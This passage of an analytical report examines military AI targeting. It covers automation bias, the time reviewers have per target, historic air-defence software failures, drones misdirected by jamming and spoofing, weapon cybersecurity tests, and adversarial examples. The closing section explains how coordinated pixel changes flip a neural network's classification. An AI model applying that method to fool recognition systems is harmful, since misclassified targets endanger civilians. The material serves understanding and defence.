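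When operators used the software, their accuracy held steady as they tired, but their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, these ratings help determine what the Navy sends to investigate or destroy an object. A tired operator who is confident about a false alarm could waste a mission or cause more serious harm. The study cannot show that the software kept accuracy steady, because nobody did the task while tired without it.

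This experiment gives better reason than the others to think that trained people can review imperfect software competently. But the operators had up to three hours for a search containing ten targets, and the sea floor did not change during the search.

Advice can also sway military trainees on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then decide how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 48% changed their decision, and the rate was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Nearly all of these cadets changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some of the first changes may have happened just because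 the cadets were asked twice.

Senior officers, at least, do not describe themselves as deferring to AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI that advises on strategy. They trusted it more if it was precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. But an officer may sincerely say in a survey that they value human control and still approve a recommendation without checking it when a deadline is close.

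### Differences from a real targeting cell

No one died if a participant in these experiments made a mistake. Real stakes might make people more careful, but they also bring fear, fatigue and pressure from superiors. The tasks were also often short. The cadets finished the whole aircraft survey in a median of 12 minutes, while a reviewer in a war may look at targets for weeks and grow used to the software. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their game does not resemble real military procedures.

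*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one military AI system often do not transfer to another. A result about identifying aircraft, for example, may have little bearing on a program that searches phone records. But the differences between systems sometimes suggest how a result would change. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas Maven's software can put a box around an object before the analyst has looked at it. Automation bias could therefore be stronger with Maven than in the experiments, because the analyst would have no first answer to defend.

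The experiments by Kahn and colleagues also measured only one form of automation bias, which is following a wrong recommendation. They could not detect cases where people miss an error because they expect the software to flag it, as reportedly happened at Minab. The 8% figure for cadets therefore doesn't measure how often officers would catch an error that the software failed to flag.

Organisations can produce the same result when no individual is biased. If the standing procedure requires staff to accept the software's output unless they can disprove it, even an alert reviewer will approve many errors. Kahn and colleagues would attribute these errors to the senior officers who wrote the procedure, and a survey of individual cadets cannot detect this cause.

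### Why better software can make reviewers less watchful

A reviewer who finds a mistake in one of every five recommendations has good reason to keep looking. If better software reduces that to one in 500, the reviewer may go days without finding a mistake and start to treat the check as routine. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

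Smith and colleagues cite visual search studies in which people looking for something rare gave up too early. They also describe a tendency to stop searching after finding one target. An analyst may check the object that the software has boxed without looking at the rest of the picture, and so miss a family standing in the yard.

Better software can still reduce the total number of errors, even if reviewers become less careful. The number that gets through depends on both:

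*share of recommendations that are wrong and get through = e × (1 − c)*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. Suppose 4% are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those, so errors get through in 4 of every 1,000 recommendations. An upgrade then halves the error rate to 2%. If reviewers relax and catch only 85% of errors, 3 in 1,000 get through, which is still an improvement. If they catch only 70%, 6 in 1,000 get through, which is worse than before the upgrade.

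A force that measures only the software's accuracy would miss this, because it would see the error rate fall from 4% to 2% in both cases. It would have to slip known errors into the reviewers' work to find out how many they catch.

Bad software has the opposite effect. Smith and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which operators respond less to alerts after too many false ones. Obvious mistakes are especially damaging to trust. In one experiment they cite, people lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the hard ones. An analyst who has seen a program label clouds as school buses may well ignore it when it correctly finds a person hidden in bushes.

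### How long a reviewer has for each target

Even an attentive reviewer needs time to catch an error. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on an interview with Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure the system's capacity, not the number of targets American forces strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, an average of about 342 a day.

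Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day without a break, for a combined 14,400 minutes a day. The table shows how much time that leaves for each target if one person reviews it, and if three people have to review it in turn.

| Targets a day | One reviewer per target | Three reviewers per target, each |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5,000 | Under 3 minutes | Under 1 minute |

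The targeting cell in the Maven exercises had about 20 people, but a command at war may have many more reviewers. It would need 100 to review 5,000 targets a day at 14 minutes each. The average also doesn't reflect the heavier workload on the busiest days, such as during the opening attack on Iran.

In three minutes, a reviewer can read the entry and look at a recent picture. Finding older pictures to compare, searching for a website or asking a colleague who knows the area would usually take longer. A reviewer under time pressure therefore rechecks information already in the record without looking for outside evidence.

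The effects of more targets and less review time also multiply. In a hypothetical case where 2% of 1,000 daily targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 4 errors get through each day. With 5,000 targets and the same rates, 20 get through. If shorter reviews also mean that reviewers catch only half the errors, 50 get through, more than twelve times the original number.

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. Eventually he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had picked them. His account shows that a person can approve every target without examining any closely, though it is only one man's experience and doesn't show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. Wood and colleagues note a concern that decision-support software may strengthen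 action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. A screen full of targets that are ready to strike could encourage this bias.

The US military replies that commanders always make the final decision. Klare notes that officers are supposed to review every target before an order to strike. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London institute Chatham House, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Making the final decision leaves a commander fully responsible for a strike, but a commander with two minutes and a one-line description can still have no way to spot the mistake.

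A better defence is that software saves reviewers time as well as giving them more to review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "cut through the noise". If software does the searching and copying, reviewers could spend their time on the difficult cases. In the example with 5,000 targets, suppose 4,500 are straightforward and need one minute each. The 20 reviewers would then have nearly 20 minutes for each of the other 500, which is more than they had per target when there were 1,000 a day.

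Giving difficult cases more review time works only if someone can tell which cases are difficult. A blurred image or a low confidence score is easy to set aside for a longer look. An old record with exact coordinates and a definite label looks straightforward, so it would get one minute unless the sorting was also based on when the record was last checked.

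## Software faults and mistaken shootdowns in fielded weapons

Air defence crews usually have far less time to catch an error than analysts checking a target list. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 travelled about a mile a second, so armed forces let computers do much of the identifying of aircraft and missiles, and sometimes let computers fire at them. The older systems follow rules engineers wrote rather than patterns learned from examples, but they have been classifying objects under time pressure since the 1980s, and official investigators have studied several of their worst failures in detail.

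### How an air defence system classifies an aircraft

A radar sends out pulses, and each echo gives an object's position. A computer joins successive positions into a track, which shows the object's height, speed and direction. The system and its crew then classify the object from several kinds of evidence:

- **Path.** An object falling steeply at several times the speed of sound is probably a ballistic missile. One that flies straight at the radar may be an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, or an aircraft coming home to a nearby airfield.
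- **Identification signal.** A ground station sends out a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. This is called "identification friend or foe", or IFF. Mode II is a military code, Mode III is the one airliners use, and Mode IV is an encrypted military code. Military aircraft can also reply on Mode III.
- **Context.** The crew can check flight schedules and airline corridors, call the pilot by radio, and look for signals from a fighter's radar.

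A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code.

Crews can approve each shot themselves or choose an automatic mode, in which the system can engage the target unless someone stops it. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes a mode of the American Patriot system in which the radar may lock onto a target without an operator's intervention. A system that can also fire without intervention is an autonomous weapon under the US directive.

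### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system, which combined a powerful radar with computers that could track many aircraft at once. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

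The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and several of their other beliefs about it were also wrong.

| Evidence | What the crew reported | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Falling fast | Rising, and above 13,000 feet when the crew fired |
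| IFF signal | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | A civilian code; the military one appeared once, probably from another aircraft |
| Route | Veering towards the ship to attack | Inside an airline corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre line |

The F-14 label seems to have come from a single reading. An operator queried an aircraft's transponder by setting a range window, which stayed in place until he moved it by hand. He had set it over Bandar Abbas, so as the airliner flew away, he may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

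A sailor then checked the airline timetable and did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone change and the flight's late departure.

Captain William Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire. He chose not to shoot when it was 20 miles away because it was emitting no fighter radar signals. It was flying about six miles a minute, so it would be within 10 miles in less than two minutes. Rogers was first told that it was descending 20 to 30 seconds before he made his decision. The officer advising him could have seen the true height on his own console but did not check. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told investigators.

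Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical experts suggested that people under stress had seen what they expected to see. Someone may instead have read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, as its height.

Cox gives a third explanation, in which the computer reassigned the airliner's track number. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was sharing its radar data and had labelled the same aircraft 4131. The computer kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly answered that it was descending, but they were describing the American jet.

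Cox presents this as fact, while *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of how the US military develops software, treats it only as possible. It would explain why several people believed the aircraft was descending. But one petty officer repeatedly called out a falling altitude, so he would have had to keep checking the wrong track.

Aegis also made the mistake more likely. Its large screens showed a flat map, and operators had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, told Ding that in the 1970s he had argued unsuccessfully for displaying the rate of change in altitude. After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the main screens.

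Aegis supplied an accurate height and a civilian code, but the crew concluded from other evidence that they were facing a fighter. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as having rejected a correct identification by Aegis, though strictly speaking the system did not identify types of aircraft. Investigators found no fault in the sensors, so the causes were the crew's judgment and a design that gave them too little help.

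Crowe and General George Crist, who headed Central Command, disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been listed as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner, because the crew started by assuming that an unknown aircraft from Iran was an enemy. Crist ordered a change to the guidance that had applied this assumption to every track from Iran.

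The captain of the USS Sides, Commander David Carlson, however, correctly concluded in the same few minutes that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he saw it climbing steadily and noticed that it did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. But he kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. Rogers also bears responsibility for the circumstances, since he had taken his ship into Iranian waters against standing orders.

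### The clock error at Dhahran

Software was more directly at fault on 25 February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer handled time.

When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object would be a moment later. It then searched only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

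The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software had to convert this count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals. The computer could store only 24 bits of the number, so it lost a tiny amount on every tick:

*clock error = ticks since the last restart × error per tick*

The auditors' figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times (100 × 3,600 × 10), which gives an error of about 0.343 seconds. They calculated how far this would move the range gate:

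| Hours since restart | Clock error, in seconds | Shift of the range gate, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(These shifts assume a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres.)

The system lost a target once the gate had shifted by 50%, after about 20 hours of running. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. At that rate, its gate had shifted by about 250%, so the radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

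The error had mattered little in the job engineers designed the Patriot for. They expected crews in Europe to move it every few hours and fire at Soviet aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. At that speed, eight hours of drift would move the gate by only about 18 metres.

The crew could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told them how often to do it. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this because they assumed that American crews did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that meant.

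The office had released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Until then, an instruction to restart the system every eight hours would have controlled the clock drift, although a Patriot with an accurate clock might still have missed the Scud.

### Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot units came out of the 1991 war confident in their system, despite Dhahran. Hawley (2007) argues in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, that this confidence helped cause the friendly-fire deaths in Iraq in 2003.

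On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

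Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriots in the war, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements (25%) because he includes one in which an F-16 did the shooting. Hawley's figure is therefore a better measure of how often the Patriot fired at the wrong target.

Mistaken shootdowns were a large share of Patriot engagements by either percentage because there were so few enemy missiles to fire at, but the software was rarely wrong about any one aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in only two million observations would be one error per million.

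Because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, a missing IFF reply was also a poor indication that a target was hostile. If just 1% of the 41,000 or so coalition flights had failed to reply, that would have been 410 friendly flights, compared with only nine enemy missiles to engage.

The task force found that the encrypted Mode IV signal "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Register (2004) reports that the British inquiry linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's own IFF system. In the F/A-18 case, Ding describes a fault that could occur when Patriot units stood close together and followed the same aircraft. Their radar pulses could produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.

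The Patriot also had design faults. Operational tests had shown that it could misclassify aircraft, but according to Hawley, neither the software upgrades nor the crews' training fully addressed the problem. Its largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Its links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", in the task force's words.

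The crew facing the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and accepted the system's classification. Part of the reason, according to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), was that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded. Army investigators told their superiors that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

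Hawley and the task force both wanted operators to have more control over firing. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and such poor IFF information. He is probably right about a crew that has only the Patriot's own screen. But a crew that can also see other radars' tracks, or knows which corridors friendly aircraft use to return, has some evidence for overruling the software. The task force recommended such corridors, better links between radars, and repairs to Mode IV.

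### Hostile drones taken for friendly ones, and recent friendly fire

Air defenders who are too slow to identify an aircraft as hostile can get people on their own side killed. On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported the next day, in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, that an American drone had been returning to the base at the same time. Two officials said the defenders may have confused the two drones and therefore made no attempt to shoot down the attacker.

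This preliminary account from anonymous officials does not establish the cause, or whether the mistake came from software or from people. If it is correct, the error at Tower 22 was the reverse of the one in the Patriot shootdowns. A rule that treats every unidentified object as hostile would have protected the base in Jordan but endangered the American drone and any other friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

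Fewer details are public about later losses. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators survived. The ship's use of Aegis does not by itself show that automation contributed, since the Vincennes crew made their fatal errors while Aegis was recording accurate data.

In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely, Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. The Defense Science Board task force had expected future wars to combine these threats and strain air defences more than Iraq had in 2003. But the United States first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in general and said that the cause was still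 under investigation, so its statement is not evidence that an automatic mode fired on the jets.

The cause of the loss of an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026 is even less certain. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down. *Iranian missile or friendly fire?* (Stephen N R) describes conflicting reports, some of which point to an Iranian missile. If a fighter was responsible, its pilot most likely made the decision to fire, though software may have helped identify the target.

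### When the crew loses control of the machine

Some accidents involve no mistake about a target. In October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise and killed nine soldiers. The cause is disputed, with some accounts blaming the gun's computer and others a mechanical failure. These faults would need different repairs, but either can make an automatic gun hit people nearby before anyone has time to stop it.

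The drone boat that rammed another in a US naval test in July 2025 also had a control problem rather than a recognition problem. It was better to find this weakness in a test than in operation, because an armed boat that failed to respond to commands in a crowded strait could do much more harm.

Poor controls can also cause accidents when the crew is on board. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Ding writes that about an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to a backup mode that let crew members in different parts of the ship take over the steering. They became confused about who controlled which propeller. The system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, so the sailors could not feel what setting they had chosen.

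The crew were exhausted and poorly trained on the equipment, but federal accident investigators concluded that its design had also made their errors more likely. Other crews had been switching off the touch screens to avoid turning the rudder by accident. In a Navy survey after the collision, sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

### How the military buys its software

Ding traces accidents like these to decisions made years before. The Pentagon has traditionally developed software by the waterfall method. Officials write the full requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it out near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. One study of military aviation accidents found that 70% to 90% of the decisions affecting safety came during the concept stage, before operators had anything to test.

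According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways. Contractors may build confusing controls because they don't consult users early enough. They may fail to foresee how crews will use the system, as with the Patriots that ran for days at Dhahran. And when tests expose a fault, the military may field the system anyway. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army gave it to soldiers because it had already paid for it.

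The evidence for Ding's argument is strongest where someone had identified a fault before the accident. The Army had test results showing that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, and by Jaffe's account RCA had heard arguments for displaying whether an aircraft was climbing. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy gave its comments on the written requirements for Aegis in a single meeting of a few hours. Government auditors had examined the testing of Aegis before the Vincennes accident and reported three weeks after it that crews could often guess when and from which direction a mock attack would come.

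For comparison, Ding examines the software that planned flights during the August 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which flew out more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run, a software unit inside the US Air Force, had developed the program in short cycles with regular user feedback. When the number of flights overwhelmed it, liaison officers told the team what users needed, and the team fixed it within 12 hours.

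This comparison is weaker support for Ding's argument than his accident cases are. The Kabul program scheduled flights and did not identify targets, and Ding concedes that the evidence comes from one short mission in which a failure would have had different consequences. He also chose three accidents and one success, all American, so his study can't show how often waterfall software works safely. Aegis and the Patriot have been in service for decades, and a fair test would also count their years without accidents.

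Dhahran also fits his theory less well than he suggests. He blames the failure on the gap between the Army's users and its contractors, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. But the Army's Patriot office changed the software six times during the conflict in response to information from the field. It had the Israeli warning two weeks before the attack and corrected the code within days. The new version did not reach Dhahran in time, and a message to crews left out the one number they needed. A better-run Army office could have fixed both problems without changing how it bought software.

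Faster updates also have drawbacks. In 1991, each change to the Patriot's software shut a battery down for at least an hour or two, when a Scud might arrive at any time. Frequent changes also leave less time to test each version. Ding himself accepts that continuous updating may be unsuitable for systems such as nuclear command and control.

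## Jamming, hacking and deception

No enemy caused the clock error at Dhahran or the confusion about the airliner's altitude aboard the USS Vincennes, but an opponent who finds a similar fault can trigger it when it will do the most damage.

Scharre lists hacking, spoofing and "behavioral hacking" among the dangers an adversary adds. Behavioral hacking means exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour without tampering with its software. For example, if an air defence battery fires automatically at anything that falls fast enough, an enemy could get it to waste missiles on cheap dummies.

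A failure rate measured in peaceful tests therefore says little about war. A simple formula shows why:

*failure rate in war = q × a + (1 − q) × r*

Here *r* is the failure rate in ordinary conditions, *q* is the share of missions in which the enemy tries a trick, and *a* is how often the trick works. Suppose a drone fails once in 10,000 ordinary missions, and the enemy tries a trick in 20% of missions and succeeds half the time. The drone will fail in about 10% of missions, 1,000 times as often as in ordinary conditions. Making it ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions would hardly change its overall failure rate.

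Peaceful tests measure only *r*. The enemy chooses *q* and can keep it at zero for months while the drone builds a good safety record.

### How a drone loses its way

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite from the time the signal took to arrive, and it needs four satellites to fix its position. The signals are very faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them, which is called jamming and leaves the receiver unable to fix its position. A transmitter can also imitate the signals, which is called spoofing and causes the receiver to report a false position as true.

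A jammed drone has to estimate its position from its own instruments. Motion sensors measure acceleration, and a computer adds up the results to work out how far the drone has travelled. If a sensor has a small constant error, the mistake grows with the square of the time:

*position error = ½ × sensor error × time²*

A sensor error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, makes the drone's estimate of its position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 16 kilometres after half an hour. A compass and an airspeed sensor can slow the growth of this position error, but neither measures the wind. A steady side wind of 10 metres per second would carry the drone 36 kilometres off course in an hour if nothing on board corrected for it.

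Spoofing can send a drone astray while its instruments seem to be working. If false signals place the drone 30 kilometres east of its true position, it will steer west to compensate and arrive 30 kilometres west of its target. Some drones compare the satellite position with readings from their motion sensors and reject the satellite position if the two disagree. The drone then starts to drift, like a jammed drone.

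Distance makes all these errors worse. In March 2026, Ukraine attacked Russian targets up to 1,000 kilometres from its territory, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Over that distance, a three-degree heading error puts a drone 52 kilometres off course. The Russian port of Ust-Luga, one of the targets, is less than 50 kilometres from the Auvere power station in Estonia.

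### Drones that came down in other countries

Four Ukrainian military drones, all carrying explosives, came down in Finland in March and April 2026. In September, Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had pushed the drones off course, according to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. The drones hurt nobody and damaged no property, and prosecutors closed the cases. The investigators had examined the wreckage, studied observation data and exchanged information with Ukraine, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026).

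The Estonian evidence is weaker. On 25 March 2026 a drone hit the chimney at Auvere without injuring anyone or affecting the power supply. The head of Estonia's security service said at the time that it was Ukrainian. In October prosecutors closed the case because the explosion had left too little of the drone to establish where it came from, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). They found no sign of a deliberate attack on Estonia. Their finding does not contradict the security service, which may have been confident of something that prosecutors could not prove from wreckage.

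An armed drone had already exploded in southern Estonia in August 2025, again without hurting anyone. Kauno diena's *Estijoje aptikta Ukrainos drono nuolaužų* reports the security chief's preliminary view that it was a Ukrainian drone diverted by Russian jamming. He said it would have done great damage if it had hit a house.

On 7 May 2026, two drones hit an oil depot in the Latvian city of Rezekne, starting a small fire and damaging four empty fuel tanks. Officials said that jamming might have disoriented the drones, according to The Media Line's *Drones That Hit Oil Facility in Latvia Likely Misdirected From Ukraine*. A week later, the Latvian prime minister announced that she would resign. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) attributes her decision to a coalition crisis that the drones set off.

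On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet on NATO duty shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, the first such shootdown there. The Estonian military said Russia was heavily jamming and spoofing GPS at the time, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). An air alert in Latvia the same day stopped trains and school exams.

Drone boats can stray too. The Ukrainian navy said on 5 June that it had lost control of one because of Russian electronic warfare, and that the boat had ended up near the Romanian coast. A naval drone exploded in the port of Constanța that day, after the authorities had evacuated the area. According to Marica's *Constanța Port drone explosion*, Romania had not yet established where the drone came from. Romania later sent Ukraine 14 questions about the incident, Romania Insider reported in *Romania expects Ukraine to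 explain June 5 naval drone incident* (2026).

None of these incidents injured anyone, but on 29 May a stray Russian drone crashed into a block of flats in Galati, Romania, slightly injuring two people. A Romanian general said it was not an attack on Romania, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026). Romanian specialists identified the drone as a Geran-2, but the published findings do not explain why it strayed, so they do not show that jamming was responsible.

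People can also be too quick to blame jamming. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports, citing the Estonian defence minister, Martin Herem, that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia that year by late November and six had come down there, including the one the jet shot down. Herem listed mistakes in a drone's settings and damage from Russian air defences as possible causes besides jamming. He said that nobody could explain why one drone had crossed Lithuania and Latvia to reach Estonia on 11 November. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night.

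Herem compared the 39 drones that entered Estonia with the thousands that had attacked Russian targets nearby. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonia and no more than 0.3% came down there. The true number of incursions may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. These figures also don't measure how many drones went off course, since others may have come down at sea or in Russia.

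Ukraine says that Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. Russia would need spoofing to do this, because jamming only removes the signal and cannot steer a drone to a chosen place. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that a Ukrainian official accused Russia of spoofing. But spoofing meant only to protect a port could also send drones over the border, and the Finnish investigators found jamming and wind. The public evidence fits a side effect of Russia's defences at least as well as a plan to hit its neighbours.

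Shooting down stray drones is also risky. Herem pointed out that guns cannot fire in every direction, because everything they fire lands somewhere.

### Breaking into a weapon's software

A jammer interferes with the signals a weapon receives. A hacker changes the weapon's software or takes over its controls, and could use it against its owner's troops.

The GAO's 2018 review of weapon cybersecurity drew on security tests the Pentagon ran on its own weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. Testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the systems under development that they examined. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic.

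A GAO follow-up in 2021 found that weapon programmes were doing more security tests and had better access to specialists. But three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had signed them without any cybersecurity requirements. The two audits show that officials' confidence in a weapon was poor evidence of its security. Both are now old, however, and they show what friendly testers could do rather than how often an enemy has succeeded.

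A flaw shared by a whole fleet is much more useful to an attacker than a flaw in one weapon. If each flaw took a day to find, an attacker would need 500 days to seize 500 drones with different flaws, but might need only one day if they all ran the same code. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for a digital rights group, warned that an attacker who can seize one drone may be able to seize every drone of that type. He added that people may take longer to notice that the enemy controls a weapon if they are far from it or only approve targets that an algorithm has selected.

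Eckersley was warning of a possible takeover rather than reporting one. An attacker also needs a way to connect to each drone. The self-targeting drones that Ukraine recovered had no antennas, so nobody could have hijacked them by radio in flight.

### Deceiving recognition software

Building a dummy is the oldest way to fool a targeting system. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The decoys fooled the people who watched drone video and chose the targets, so people are vulnerable to them as well as software. A good decoy may be more useful against software, because a dummy that fools one copy of a program will probably fool all the others.

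Camouflage also works in the field, and Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, blamed it for many of the targets that automatic targeting misses.

Both kinds of deception can put civilians in danger. A missile aimed at a dummy launcher beside a farmhouse may kill the family inside. If an army hides real launchers in farm trucks, its opponent may lower the threshold for reporting trucks as military. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles on a road, going from the middle threshold to the low one caught only one more military vehicle but quadrupled the number of civilian vehicles reported as military.

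A newer method uses the way neural networks add up evidence. Suppose software looks at a picture of a farm truck with 40,000 pixels and scores "farm truck" 2 points above "rocket launcher". Changing any one pixel from black to white would move this gap by 0.01, up for some pixels and down for others. If someone brightens or darkens every pixel at random by 1% of that range, the gap typically moves by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker instead chooses the direction that favours "rocket launcher" for each pixel, the changes add up:

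*40,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 4*

"Rocket launcher" now leads by 2 points, though a person would probably see the same truck. Real networks are less regular than this, but the example shows why ordinary tests can miss the problem. Blur and bad light don't systematically push pixels toward the wrong label, so they are unlikely to produce the worst combination of changes, which an attacker deliberately looks for.

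Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. They have also made physical ones, including a toy turtle whose markings caused computer vision systems to label it a rifle. Eckersley notes that these attacks are easiest when the attacker can inspect the network, but can also work when the attacker can only test it from outside. In war, an enemy may get to inspect the network. Ukrainian officials say they inspected the code of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

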